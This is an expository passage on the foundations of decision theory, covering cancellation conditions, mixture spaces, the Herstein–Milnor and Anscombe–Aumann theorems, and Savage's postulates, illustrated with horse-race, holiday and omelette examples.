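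The scheme is also hard to express without numbers. Delgrande and Renne report in *The Logic of Qualitative Probability* that the logician Krister Segerberg called it "formidable". In the logical language he used, the formula for each condition grows at least exponentially with the condition's length.

Snow notes that Scott offered no normative argument for counting how often each state occurs, and supplies one. If each bet in the horse example has a prize of $1 instead of a holiday, and the agent chooses one bet from each row of the table, she chooses the four on the left because she strictly prefers each to its alternative. Her bets pay $2 in total if horse 1, 3 or 4 wins, and $1 if horse 2 or 5 wins. The four bets she rejected would have paid the same total whichever horse won, so she is mistaken if she thinks her four bets have better prospects.

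This is a problem for her only if she judges a collection by judging its members one at a time. Her original domain contains single bets with two possible prizes. Holding several bets at once can pay $2, a new prize about which she has expressed no preference. Mackenzie (2016), in *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms*, makes the more general point that attempts to justify cancellation usually rely on a richer model, such as one with preferences over collections of securities. So the defence of the long conditions brings back some of the structure they were meant to replace.

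Snow himself thinks the agent has broken no rule of rational belief, but has failed at the specific task of choosing the best collection of bets.

### No finite list for utility differences

The difficulty does not disappear when the probabilities are known. Suppose an agent considers only fair coin tosses between two prizes. If she maximises expected utility, she weakly prefers a toss between x and w to one between y and z exactly when

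u(x) + u(w) ≥ u(y) + u(z), or equivalently u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w).

Her preferences between coin tosses are therefore comparisons of utility differences. As mentioned in the last section, Scott and Suppes (1958) proved in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement* that no finite list of universal axioms picks out the finite sets of such comparisons that a utility function can represent. A universal axiom, such as transitivity, begins with "for all x, y, z …" and does not require anything to exist.

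They illustrate the obstacle with ten prizes. In the numbers of their general construction, the utilities are

1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 1024, 1032, 1034, 1050, 1054.

The gaps between neighbouring prizes are 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the lower group, and 8, 2, 16 and 4 in the upper group, so each group spans a distance of 30. The agent's comparisons agree with these numbers, except that she considers the distance from 1 to 31 smaller than the distance from 1024 to 1054. No other utilities can fit her comparisons either, because each gap in the lower group must equal one in the upper group, which makes the two total distances equal.

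If we remove any one prize, however, the remaining nine have a utility function. Removing the prize at 1, 31, 1024 or 1054 eliminates the faulty comparison. Removing any other prize merges two small gaps into one that no other gap matches in size, which leaves enough freedom to choose utilities that fit.

Scott and Suppes constructed such a set for every even number of prizes from ten upwards. A universal axiom with six variables concerns at most six prizes at a time, so it cannot exclude a set of ten prizes if every smaller part is acceptable. Any finite list of universal axioms has a maximum number of variables per axiom, and there is always a faulty set with more prizes than that, so no finite list can exclude every faulty set. Suppes later extended the result to Savage's framework, where adding finitely many universal axioms (expressible in elementary logic) to the five rationality axioms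 does not guarantee a representation on finite domains.

The theorem leaves open whether a finite list of axioms could succeed if some of them were existence claims. In 1960 Suppes thought this unlikely for a theory that must still hold after we delete prizes, but he and Scott had no proof.

An infinite list of axioms may also be uninformative or too weak. We could list every acceptable pattern of comparisons for one prize, then for two, and so on, but Suppes calls such a list completely uninformative. He and Scott had hoped to use an infinite scheme for adding intervals, along with a finite number of other axioms. Robert McNaughton then found a set of 22 elements that satisfies these axioms but has no utility function. A full cancellation scheme rules out such examples because it covers every way linear inequalities can add up to a contradiction.

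### What a richer domain provides

Fishburn's choice is therefore between a few simple axioms with a rich domain and an unlimited list of complicated axioms with a sparse one. Narens (1974), in *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability*, describes a matching division between methods of proof. For finite structures, theorists solve sets of inequalities, while for infinite ones they use constructions that resemble a method Otto Hölder published in 1901.

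A rich domain can replace the long conditions because it makes them follow from the simple ones. The example of the horses shows how. The trouble there is that the events on each side overlap, since horse 1, for instance, occurs in two events on the left. When events do not overlap, de Finetti's axioms already allow us to add comparisons. Suppose A ≻ B and C ≻ D, where A does not overlap C and B does not overlap D. If we add the part of C outside B to both sides of A ≻ B, and the part of B outside C to both sides of C ≻ D, we get

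A ∪ (C without B) ≻ B ∪ C ≻ D ∪ (B without C).

By transitivity, the first event is more likely than the last. Adding B ∩ C to both gives A ∪ C ≻ B ∪ D.

Now add one toss of a coin to the domain, so that each state divides into a heads half and a tails half, and suppose the agent considers the two halves of every state equally likely. Let 1H be the event that horse 1 wins and the coin lands heads. If A ≻ B, then the heads half of A is more likely than the heads half of B. Otherwise the tails half of B would also be at least as likely as the tails half of A, and adding the halves would give B ≽ A. We can also exchange the heads half of any state for its tails half, because they are equally likely. The four judgements therefore imply these:

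| Original judgement | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|
| {4} ≻ {1, 3} | 4H | 1H, 3H |
| {2, 3} ≻ {1, 4} | 2H, 3H | 1T, 4H |
| {1, 5} ≻ {3, 4} | 1H, 5H | 3T, 4T |
| {1, 3, 4} ≻ {2, 5} | 1T, 3T, 4T | 2H, 5H |

No half occurs twice in the same column, so we can add the four comparisons. Both columns contain the same eight halves, so the agent would have to consider an event more likely than itself. She can't keep her four judgements, regard the coin as fair in every state, and satisfy de Finetti's axioms on the larger domain. Her preferences therefore can't be coherently extended to a domain with such a coin, although they break no simple axiom on the original one.

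The same argument works for cancellation conditions of any length. If a state occurs up to k times in the lists, we divide it into k equally likely parts so that each occurrence gets its own part. So if every state in a domain can be divided into any number of equally likely parts, and the domain satisfies de Finetti's axioms, then it satisfies every cancellation condition.

Such a domain also makes probabilities much more precise. If there are only two states and the agent considers the first more likely, its probability could be 0.6 or 0.9. But if she also considers it more likely than a win by any 612 tickets in a fair lottery of 1,000, and less likely than a win by any 613, its probability must lie between 0.612 and 0.613. Cancellation conditions cannot provide this precision on a sparse domain, because they guarantee only that some probability function exists.

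Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg suggested coins as a source of auxiliary events. Snow doubts that de Finetti would have welcomed this, since de Finetti knew that auxiliary events could rescue his conjecture and did not use them. Suppes objects, as he did in the distributor's case, that a small domain is not irrational. He argues that thinking about sequences of coin tosses is unlikely to help a patient decide whether to have major surgery.

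A rich domain need not have divisible states. Mackenzie proves a theorem for domains that may contain indivisible states, called atoms. He assumes a continuity axiom and requires that, for each atom, there are three non-overlapping events, each made up of less likely atoms and at least as likely as the atom itself. Suppose a parcel is late and, as long as it has not come, its chance of arriving in the next hour is always p. If each possible arrival hour is an atom, Mackenzie's requirement holds when p is at most ¼, because the later hours are then together at least three times as likely as the next one. The requirement can be met only if there are infinitely many such hours.

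### Finite structure

In *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) avoided infinite domains because nobody can compare infinitely many alternatives. They thought the precision of measurements in physics justified using infinite sets there, but saw no comparable evidence about choice. Their theorem uses the equally spaced prizes described in the last section and an event that the agent considers exactly as likely to happen as not.

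Equal spacing lets us measure utility by counting. The best prize gets any number we like, the next gets one less, and so on down the list. Two distances are equal if they contain the same number of steps. This rules out Scott and Suppes's faulty comparison, provided the domain contains the intermediate prizes. With their numbers, the domain would need a prize at every whole number from 1 to 1,054. The distances from 1 to 31 and from 1,024 to 1,054 would then contain 30 steps each, and the agent would have to treat them as equal.

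Once we have the utilities, we can calculate probabilities from indifference. Suppose an agent is indifferent between two gambles on an event E. One yields a prize with utility 4 if E occurs and 8 if it does not, while the other yields −8 if E occurs and 12 if it does not. If s is her probability for E, then

4s + 8(1 − s) = −8s + 12(1 − s),

so s = ¼. A further axiom requires that for every event there are prizes that produce a useful indifference of this kind. With at least five prizes, the axioms fix all the probabilities completely, and fix utility up to its zero and unit.

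A finite domain with only a few prizes allows only certain fractions as probabilities. In an example with four prizes, Davidson and Suppes describe two incompatible events with probabilities of ¼ and ⅖. The probability that one or the other occurs should be 13/20, but no event in the structure can have that probability. Their numbers for an event and its negation always add up to 1, which is enough to calculate the expected utility of gambles with two outcomes. But the numbers are not additive in general, so they do not form an ordinary probability function.

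Suppes's 1974 paper offers another finite compromise. It keeps de Finetti's axioms and adds a finite family of standard events, such as the results of tossing a fair coin ten times. If one standard event is at least as likely as another, some standard event must make up the difference. This fixes the probabilities of the standard events exactly, and they obey the ordinary laws of probability. Any other event gets only an upper and a lower bound, which for ten tosses are at most 1/1,024 apart.

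## What structure do theorems about lotteries need?

Unlike Davidson and Suppes, who kept their domain finite, von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent ranks every lottery over the available prizes, however small the differences in probability. With this much structure in the domain, a few short axioms on preference guarantee an expected-utility representation.

Israel Herstein and John Milnor generalized the theorem in 1953. In their version, the prospects need not be lotteries, as long as we can mix any two of them. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, explains that Herstein and Milnor wanted to avoid topological assumptions, which are assumptions about which lotteries are close to each other.

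### Mixture spaces

A mixture space is a set with an operation that takes any two members x and y and any weight λ from 0 to 1, and returns a member of the set, written λx + (1 − λ)y. The plus sign here stands for mixing. If x and y are lotteries, the mixture is a λ chance of playing x and otherwise y. Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, lists Herstein and Milnor's three conditions on the operation:

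- 1x + 0y = x, so a certainty of x is the same prospect as x.
- λx + (1 − λ)y = (1 − λ)y + λx, so the order of the two prospects makes no difference.
- μ(λx + (1 − λ)y) + (1 − μ)y = λμx + (1 − λμ)y, so we can simplify a mixture of a mixture if y occurs in both.

For example, suppose a traveller has an even chance of winning a ticket that gives her an even chance of going to Cardiff, and she goes to Amsterdam if she loses at either stage. Under the third condition, this is the same prospect as a ¼ chance of Cardiff and a ¾ chance of Amsterdam.

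The conditions imply that mixing x with itself gives x, which is not true of every kind of mixing. Mongin cites a case from chemistry in which two different gasolines, each with an octane number of 100, blend into one with an octane number of 105.

The third condition is weaker than the usual rule for compound lotteries, which identifies any two lotteries that give the same overall chances of the same prizes. Mongin compares a ¼ chance of $3 and otherwise a lottery between $1 (with chance ⅓) and $2 (with chance ⅔) with the lottery we get by exchanging $1 and $3. Both give a ¼ chance of $1, a ½ chance of $2 and a ¼ chance of $3, but a mixture space may count them as different prospects. An agent who satisfies the preference axioms below will still be indifferent between them, because the resulting utility function depends only on the overall chances. Mongin doubts that we gain much from the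 weaker condition, and recommends adding two more, which make every mixture space equivalent to a convex set. (A convex set, such as a triangle, contains the whole line between any two of its points.)

Theorems about lotteries require the domain to contain every mixture of its members. A traveller who ranks only three holidays doesn't meet this requirement. If an agent satisfies the preference axioms and strictly prefers one prospect to another, the domain must contain infinitely many prospects. A mixture space can be finite, but then an agent who satisfies the axioms must be indifferent between all its members. Mongin describes one with three members in which, as in rock, paper, scissors, any genuine mixture of two members is the one that beats the other.

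### The axioms and the proof

Herstein and Milnor's theorem requires completeness and transitivity, together with two axioms about mixtures:

- **Independence:** for any x, y and z, and any weight α strictly between 0 and 1, x ≽ y exactly when αx + (1 − α)z ≽ αy + (1 − α)z.
- **Continuity:** for any x, y and z, the set of weights α at which αx + (1 − α)y ≽ z is closed, and so is the set at which z ≽ αx + (1 − α)y.

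A set of weights is closed if it contains every weight that its members approach. So if the agent weakly prefers a lottery to z when the chance of winning is 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, she must also weakly prefer it when she is certain to win. Herstein and Milnor's independence axiom was weaker than full independence. It requires only that if x ∼ y, then an even mixture of x and z is exactly as good as an even mixture of y and z. Denti notes that the weaker axiom makes the proof much harder, and proves the theorem with full independence.

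The conclusion is that a function U represents the agent's preferences and is linear, which means that

U(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λU(x) + (1 − λ)U(y).

Conversely, any preferences that such a function represents satisfy all the axioms.

The proof is simplest if the domain has a best prospect b and a worst prospect w. If b and w are equally good, the agent is indifferent between all prospects, so a constant function represents her preferences. Suppose, then, that b ≻ w.

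We first need to show that a higher chance of b is always better. Compare a 0.8 chance of b with a 0.6 chance, where the alternative is w in both cases. The 0.8 lottery is better than w, by independence, because we can mix both sides of b ≻ w with w. By the third condition on mixtures, the 0.6 lottery is the same prospect as a ¾ chance of the 0.8 lottery and a ¼ chance of w. This is worse than the 0.8 lottery, again by independence, because it replaces a quarter of that lottery with w. The same argument works for any two chances.

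Next, we look for a mixture of b and w that is as good as a given prospect x. Closure under mixing ensures that the domain contains such a mixture for every weight on b from 0 to 1. Completeness ensures that the agent compares each mixture with x, so every weight belongs to at least one of two sets: the weights at which the mixture is at least as good as x, and those at which x is at least as good as the mixture. The first set contains 1 and the second contains 0. By continuity, both sets are closed. Two non-empty closed sets that cover the interval from 0 to 1 must share a member, so there is a weight at which x and the mixture are equally good. This weight is unique because a higher chance of b is always better, and we take it as U(x).

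For the traveller who finds Bangkok exactly as good as a ¾ chance of Cardiff, the two sets run from ¾ to 1 and from 0 to ¾, and they share ¾. If she did not rank Bangkok against the lotteries with chances between 0.7 and 0.8, the sets would run from 0.8 to 1 and from 0 to 0.7. Both would be closed but would share nothing. The original two sets would also share nothing if the domain lacked the lottery with a chance of ¾.

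U represents the agent's preferences, because by transitivity she ranks x and y in the same order as the two lotteries that match them. To show that U is linear, we replace x and y in the mixture λx + (1 − λ)y, one at a time, with the lotteries that match them. By independence, neither replacement changes how good the mixture is. The resulting lottery contains only b and w, and its chance of b is λU(x) + (1 − λ)U(y), so this is the utility of the original mixture. For instance, if the traveller finds Edinburgh exactly as good as a ½ chance of Cardiff, an even chance of Bangkok or Edinburgh matches a ⅝ chance of Cardiff.

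Let the utility of a prize be U of receiving it for certain. A lottery over finitely many prizes is a mixture of these certain outcomes, so by linearity its value is its expected utility, the sum of the prizes' utilities, each multiplied by the prize's chance. Since x is exactly as good as a lottery that gives b with chance U(x) and w otherwise, any other linear representation V must give x the value U(x)V(b) + (1 − U(x))V(w). V therefore differs from U only in its zero and unit.

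With finitely many prizes, the axioms imply that there is a best and a worst lottery. If a domain has neither, Denti assigns utilities of 0 and 1 to two prospects that aren't equally good, then applies the proof to ever larger ranges around them. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, and the traveller finds Cardiff exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.2 chance of a world cruise and a 0.8 chance of Amsterdam. The cruise then has a utility of 1/0.2 = 5. A wider range never changes a utility we have already found, because the same indifferences determine it.

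### A domain with one gamble

Adding gambles to a set of three holidays shows what the mixture space assumption contributes. Suppose another traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. Each gamble leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and we describe it by its chance of Cardiff.

| Gambles in the domain | Her ranking, best first | Utility of Bangkok |
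|---|---|---|
| None | Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam | Between 0 and 1 |
| 0.5 | Cardiff, Bangkok, 0.5 gamble, Amsterdam | Between 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | Cardiff, 0.75 gamble, Bangkok, 0.5 gamble, Amsterdam | Between 0.5 and 0.75 |
| Every chance from 0 to 1 | One gamble is level with Bangkok | Exactly the chance in that gamble |

The 0.5 gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so if she prefers Bangkok to it, Bangkok's utility must exceed 0.5. The 0.75 gamble sets an upper limit of 0.75 in the same way. But we still can't tell whether she would prefer Bangkok to a 0.6 chance of Cardiff, because utilities both above and below 0.6 fit her ranking.

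We also learn little from the sparse domain about whether she maximises expected utility. With one gamble, any complete and transitive ranking that puts Cardiff strictly first and Amsterdam strictly last has a representation, wherever Bangkok and the gamble fall between them. She cannot violate independence on this domain, even if she would as soon as we offered her more gambles.

Gambles with rational probabilities would be enough to fix the utility of Bangkok, since by comparing Bangkok with them we could narrow the range of possible utilities as much as we like. If the utility were 1/√2, which is irrational, none of these gambles would be exactly as good as Bangkok, but only one number would fit all her preferences. The proof needs the other gambles because it defines the utility of Bangkok using a gamble she finds exactly as good.

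In *Axioms for measuring utility on partial mixture sets*, O'Callaghan (2018) studies domains that lack some mixtures, and finds that he has to strengthen Herstein and Milnor's preference axioms to compensate. An earlier version of the paper uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's example of a glass of milk, a glass of tea and a cup of coffee. People often choose between mixtures of milk and tea, but not between mixtures of tea and coffee.

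### Continuity and lexicographic preferences

Continuity excludes agents who care about one thing infinitely more than another. Suppose the prizes are death, survival with nothing, and survival with $1, and an agent compares lotteries by her chance of survival, considering her expected winnings only if the chances of survival are equal. Such preferences are called lexicographic because they work like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

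She prefers survival with $1 to survival with nothing, and either to death. If a lottery between survival with $1 and death carries any chance of death, however small, she would rather survive with nothing for certain. If the chance of death is zero, she prefers the lottery. So no such lottery is exactly as good as surviving with nothing, and the second step of the proof fails. The set of winning chances at which she prefers to survive with nothing contains every probability below 1 but not 1 itself, so it isn't closed.

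Her preferences satisfy all the other axioms. They satisfy independence because mixing two lotteries with a third shrinks any difference in their survival chances or expected winnings in the same proportion, without reversing it. Yet no linear utility function represents them. As the chance of winning approaches 1, the utility of the lottery would approach that of surviving with $1 while staying below that of surviving with nothing. Surviving with $1 could then have no higher utility than surviving with nothing, although she prefers it.

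We can represent her preferences by a pair of numbers for each lottery, with the chance of survival first and the expected winnings second. It is hard to call her inconsistent, since her preferences contain no cycles and she always follows the same rule. We might object that she values survival to an extreme degree, because she would refuse to cross a quiet road for any sum of money if crossing added anything at all to her risk of death. The other axioms don't restrict how much she values survival, however.

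Whether continuity is a structure axiom or a rationality axiom depends on which feature of it we emphasise. Its form alone doesn't decide this, because the earlier version requires certain lotteries to exist, whereas Herstein and Milnor's only requires certain sets of weights to be closed.

Continuity passes the test of following from the representation, even without completeness. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, note that preferences on a mixture space must satisfy continuity if a set of real-valued linear functions represents them. But Suppes conceded in 1974 that a test of rationality based on the intended numbers is extrinsic. Continuity would no longer follow from the representation if we used pairs of numbers instead of single numbers.

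Coherent extendibility also gives a mixed result. Once the domain contains all the lotteries, adding further prospects or comparisons cannot repair the agent's violation of continuity, just as it cannot repair a preference cycle, so continuity is unlike completeness in this respect. However, three choices can reveal a cycle, whereas no finite set of choices can reveal that she violates continuity. If we offer her only lotteries whose chances are multiples of one thousandth, we can represent her ranking by giving death a utility of 0, survival with nothing a utility of 1,001, and survival with $1 a utility of 1,002. A difference of one thousandth in the chance of survival is then worth 1.001, more than any possible difference in expected winnings. Smaller differences in chance require a larger number for survival, and only on an infinite domain can there be no number large enough.

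### Acts with lotteries as consequences

In these theorems, the probabilities are part of the prospects. In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann showed how to use the same structure to derive probabilities for events that have no known chance. In *About Subjective Probability*, Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023) say this approach uses known chances as a yardstick. An Anscombe–Aumann act assigns a lottery to each of finitely many states. Anscombe and Aumann compared the states to the results of a horse race and the lotteries to spins of a roulette wheel, so the race determines which wheel we spin and the wheel determines the prize.

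The bread distributor from Suppes's example faces two states, rain and no rain. Suppose we offer him a bet that pays $26.50 if it rains and $17 if it does not, and a roulette wheel that pays $26.50 with a known chance and $17 otherwise, whatever the weather. We adjust that chance until he finds the two equally good. If this happens at 0.58, his probability for rain is 0.58. His ranking of the bread orders gave us only a range for this probability, and we had to know his utilities to get even that. With the wheel, we need to know only that he prefers $26.50 to $17.

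Anscombe and Aumann applied von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem twice, to lotteries over prizes and to lotteries over acts. They linked the two with a dominance condition and the assumption that the agent doesn't care whether we spin the wheel before or after the race. Most theorists now use a version by Fishburn, which defines the mixture of two acts state by state. An even mixture of f and g yields, in each state, an even chance of what f yields there and what g yields there. The set of all acts is then a mixture space. Fishburn assumes the preference axioms above and adds two more:

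- **Monotonicity:** if what f yields is at least as good as what g yields in every state, then f ≽ g.
- **Non-triviality:** the agent strictly prefers some act to another.

Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they have an expected-utility representation with a nonconstant utility function. The probabilities are unique, and utility is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

With two states, the derivation is short. Write [x, y] for the act that yields x if it rains and y if it does not, and let b and w be the best and worst prizes. The mixture-space theorem gives us a linear U over acts, with U[b, b] = 1 and U[w, w] = 0. An even mixture of [x, y] and [w, w] is the same act as an even mixture of [x, w] and [w, y], because both yield an even chance of x or w in rain and an even chance of y or w otherwise. By linearity,

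U[x, y] = U[x, w] + U[w, y].

The value of an act is therefore a sum with one part for each state. Now suppose that x is exactly as good as a chance v of b (and otherwise w). By monotonicity, we can replace x with that lottery in [x, w]. The result is a v chance of [b, w] and otherwise [w, w], so its value is v · U[b, w]. Let p be U[b, w], the value of a bet on rain. Since U[b, b] = 1, the value of a bet against rain is 1 − p. If y is exactly as good as a chance v′ of b, then

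U[x, y] = pv + (1 − p)v′,

which is the expected utility of the act when the probability of rain is p.

Two states and two prizes are enough for this, whereas Savage's theorem needs states that we can divide endlessly. The wheel provides the fine comparisons that Savage gets from dividing states. It also removes the problem of the five horses, in which the agent preferred four bets to four others. A ¼ chance of each bet she preferred gives her a ½ chance of Cardiff if horse 1, 3 or 4 wins, and a ¼ chance if horse 2 or 5 wins. Mixing the other four bets in the same way gives her the same chances, so the two mixtures are the same act. But independence requires her to prefer the first mixture to the second, so she violates the axioms. Unlike Snow's argument about holding several bets at once, this one introduces no new prizes.

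Some agents will object to mixing acts in this way. Suppose the distributor knows nothing about the weather and finds a bet on rain as good as a bet against it. An even mixture of the two gives him an even chance of the better prize whatever the weather. Independence requires him to find the mixture no better than either bet, but he may prefer it because he then knows his chances. Economists call this attitude ambiguity aversion. Bastianello and Vergopoulos explain that in 1989 David Schmeidler kept independence only for acts that cannot hedge each other. In Schmeidler's theory, the numbers for rain and no rain may add up to less than 1.

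### Where do the known chances come from?

Anscombe and Aumann said that they were defining one kind of probability in terms of another, so their theorem is of limited use to someone who wants to derive all probabilities from preference. Davidson and Suppes had already objected in 1956 that von Neumann and Morgenstern use numerical probabilities without explaining them in terms of behaviour. If the distributor thinks that a wheel with a stated chance of 0.58 pays out half the time, then his indifference shows that he gives rain a probability of ½. We therefore need to know what he believes about the wheel before we can use it to measure his probability for rain.

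Suppes made a different complaint in 1960, three years before Anscombe and Aumann's paper. Nobody could perform many of the constant acts in Savage's theory, and Suppes rejected the idea of rescuing them with a random mechanism that neither affects the rest of the world nor is affected by it. He called such a mechanism "a patent deus ex machina". In his view, Savage's kind of analysis was meant to extend the theory of rational behaviour to areas where thinking about random mechanisms is unnatural, and adding one defeats that aim.

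The complaint applies to Anscombe and Aumann's wheel and, to some extent, to Suppes's own theorem, which uses a fair coin. Suppes argued in 1956 that his coin doesn't presuppose numerical probabilities, and that an agent can usually find a suitable one because most decisions do not concern the fate of the whole universe. He also saw that if we allow repeated tosses, we can introduce every chance of the form k/2ⁿ directly and drop the strong structure axioms about the number of states or decisions. He thought this more honest than Savage's defence of P6, which builds the tosses into the states even though the distributor doesn't believe that the tosses affect the weather.

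Bastianello and Vergopoulos make the exchange explicit. They treat the wheel's position as part of the state of the world, so each full state combines a state of interest, such as rain, with a result of the wheel. They then need only two prizes and bets on events. But they assume that the wheel's probability is nonatomic, which means that we can divide any result with a positive chance into less probable ones. Their theory therefore still requires endless divisibility, though in the wheel rather than in the weather.

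Another response is to keep the mixtures but define them without objective probabilities. *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* (2003) defines a "subjective mixture" of two acts from the agent's preferences alone, and shows that these mixtures obey the same algebra as Anscombe and Aumann's. This answers the objection that the theory takes some probabilities for granted, but it does not make the domain any smaller. For any two acts, the domain must still contain an act that serves as their mixture.

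## Why does Savage's theorem need constant acts and endlessly divisible states?

Savage's theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) needs a very large domain of acts because it does not assume events with known chances, such as spins of a roulette wheel.

In Savage's theory, an event is a set of states. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, point out that Savage takes it for granted that acts can be spliced. For example, if f and g are in the domain, so is the act that yields what f yields if it rains and what g yields if it does not. They find that his proof also assumes, without stating it, that every consequence has a constant act, which yields that consequence in every state.

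### The omelette problem

One of Savage's own examples shows how much these assumptions add. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth egg that may be rotten. He has three options:

| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |
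| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |

The table contains six different consequences. With two states, there are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to assign a consequence to each state, and Savage's domain contains all 36 acts. The cook can perform three of them. Another six are constant acts, which he cannot perform. The remaining 27 include an act that yields a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten and no omelette if it is good. Completeness requires him to compare all 630 pairs of acts, although his three options form only three pairs.

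Suppes objected in 1960 that some of these acts are "totally unrealizable". His example was an act that ruins the omelette even if the sixth egg is fresh. He agreed that we can understand, in a general way, what such an act would be, but he thought that depending on acts nobody can perform was a severe weakness in a theory of behaviour.

The cook could perhaps ruin the omelette by dropping the bowl, but Gaifman and Liu give an example that is harder to answer. One of the constant acts makes a good six-egg omelette out of five good eggs and a rotten one. They say the cook can imagine such a miracle, but he must also take it seriously enough to rank it alongside his real options. Similarly, a traveller would have to evaluate arriving by plane on a day when the airline has cancelled the flight.

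*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends Savage by arguing that a rational agent should be able to compare any two hypothetical acts, even though agents usually choose from only a few. On this view, the 36 acts are there for the cook to compare, and it doesn't matter that the cook can choose only three of them. The paper adds that the assumption is not restrictive, because we can enlarge the domain without changing the agent's original preferences.

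That is true if the enlarged ranking only has to be complete and transitive, but not always if it must also satisfy Savage's other axioms. To satisfy them, the agent with the five horses would have to give up at least one of her original judgements. Anyone who gives this reply also concedes part of Suppes's point, since preferences between impossible acts can't show up in choices.

### The seven postulates

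We need the idea of preference given an event to state Savage's axioms, which he called postulates. The agent weakly prefers act f to act g given event E if she weakly prefers f to g after we change them to have the same consequences outside E. An event is null if she is indifferent between all acts given that event. In the final representation, the null events are those with probability zero.

- **P1:** The ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
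- **P2:** If two acts agree outside an event, the preference between them does not depend on what they yield there.
- **P3:** Given any non-null event, the agent ranks consequences in the same order as she ranks their constant acts.
- **P4:** If she would rather bet on one event than another, she would still do so if we changed the prizes, as long as winning remains better than losing.
- **P5:** She strictly prefers some constant act to another.
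- **P6:** If f ≻ g, then for any consequence x we can divide the states into finitely many events such that f remains strictly preferred if we change either act to yield x throughout any one of them.
- **P7:** If, given an event, f is at least as good as each consequence that g yields there, then f is at least as good as g given that event. The same holds with "at least as bad".

Savage proved that an agent who satisfies these postulates ranks acts by expected utility, with a single probability function and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that P1 to P6 are enough for acts with finitely many consequences.

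### From bets to probabilities

P5 gives us two prizes, one better than the other, so we can offer the agent a bet on any event. Savage counts E as at least as likely as F when the agent weakly prefers the bet on E to the bet on F. P4 ensures that this comparison does not depend on which prizes we use.

These comparisons satisfy de Finetti's axioms. Additivity, for example, follows from P2. Suppose C cannot occur together with A or with B. The bets on "A or C" and "B or C" both yield the better prize if C occurs. If we change both bets to yield the worse prize when C occurs, they become the bets on A and on B, and by P2 the preference between them stays the same.

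De Finetti's axioms allow rankings that no probability function matches, such as the ranking of the five horses, and P6 excludes these. Applied to bets, P6 gives the divisibility condition on events that Suppes classed as structural, which Gaifman and Liu break down into two simpler ones:

- **Fineness:** for any non-null event, we can divide the states into finitely many events that are each less likely than it.
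- **Tightness:** if E is more likely than F, we can add something to F that makes it more likely than before but still less likely than E.

Fineness requires infinitely many states. If there were only finitely many, some non-null event would be the least likely, or tied for least likely. Fineness would require dividing the states into finitely many events that are each less likely than that one, so all of them would be null. But the union of finitely many null events is null, so the agent would be indifferent between all acts, contrary to P5.

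Fineness also requires more than being able to split every non-null event in two. Wakker (1993), in *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage’s foundations of statistics, 1954*, shows the difference with a probability function for a number between 0 and 1. One third of the probability is spread evenly. The other two thirds is so close to 0 that every interval starting at 0, however short, contains all of it, and every other set contains either all or none of it. We can split any non-null event, because we can always divide the evenly spread part. But if we divide the numbers into finitely many sets, one of them must contain the whole two thirds, so it is more likely than the event that the number is above ½, which has a probability of only 1/6. The probabilities aren't unique either, since changing the proportions from one third and two thirds to one quarter and three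 quarters doesn't change the ranking of events.

Savage also needs tightness, which rules out strict judgements that are too slight to be represented by a difference in probability. For example, an agent guessing where a pointer will stop on a dial might consider a longer arc more likely than a shorter one and, if two arcs are equally long, favour the one with more of its length on the right. She therefore thinks the right half more likely than the left half, but if we add any arc to the left half, however short, she thinks the left more likely. Her judgements are additive and satisfy fineness. The only probability function that never reverses them makes probability proportional to length, so it gives both halves a probability of ½.

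Savage next shows how to divide any event into two equally likely parts. He starts with two roughly equal parts and a small leftover. Adding the leftover to either part makes that part at least as likely as the other. He then moves some of the leftover into the two parts, so that what remains is no more likely than what he moved, and repeats this step. After infinitely many steps, the leftover is null and the two parts are equally likely.

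We can halve the halves to get four equally likely cells, then eight, and so on, and measure any event by counting cells. If an event is more likely than five of eight cells but less likely than six, its probability is between 0.625 and 0.75. Smaller cells give narrower limits, and only one number fits within all of them, so the probability is unique. We couldn't measure probabilities this way in the bread distributor's case because there were only two states, one for each kind of weather.

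The proof requires infinitely many states, but it can work with states that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Wakker had already given an example of this when Gaifman and Liu wrote that Savage's set-up needs as many states as there are real numbers. Wakker's states are the fractions between 0 and 1, and the probability of any interval is its length. Each fraction then has probability zero, even though together they have probability 1. Savage can allow this because his probabilities are only *finitely* additive. The probability that one of several non-overlapping events happens must equal the sum of their probabilities when there are finitely many events, but it need not when there are infinitely many.

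### From probabilities to utilities

Once events have probabilities, we can treat an act with finitely many consequences as a lottery. Every event has a part with any given share of its probability, so for every lottery over finitely many consequences, some act gives each consequence the same probability as the lottery does. Savage shows that the agent is indifferent between acts that correspond to the same lottery, and then derives utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

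We use constant acts to measure how good a consequence is, whatever the state. Suppose we give the six-egg omelette a utility of 1 and the ruined omelette a utility of 0. If the cook is indifferent between the constant act of a five-egg omelette and a bet that yields the six-egg omelette if an event with probability 0.8 occurs and the ruined omelette otherwise, then the five-egg omelette has a utility of 0.8. P3 allows us to use that number in any state where a five-egg omelette occurs.

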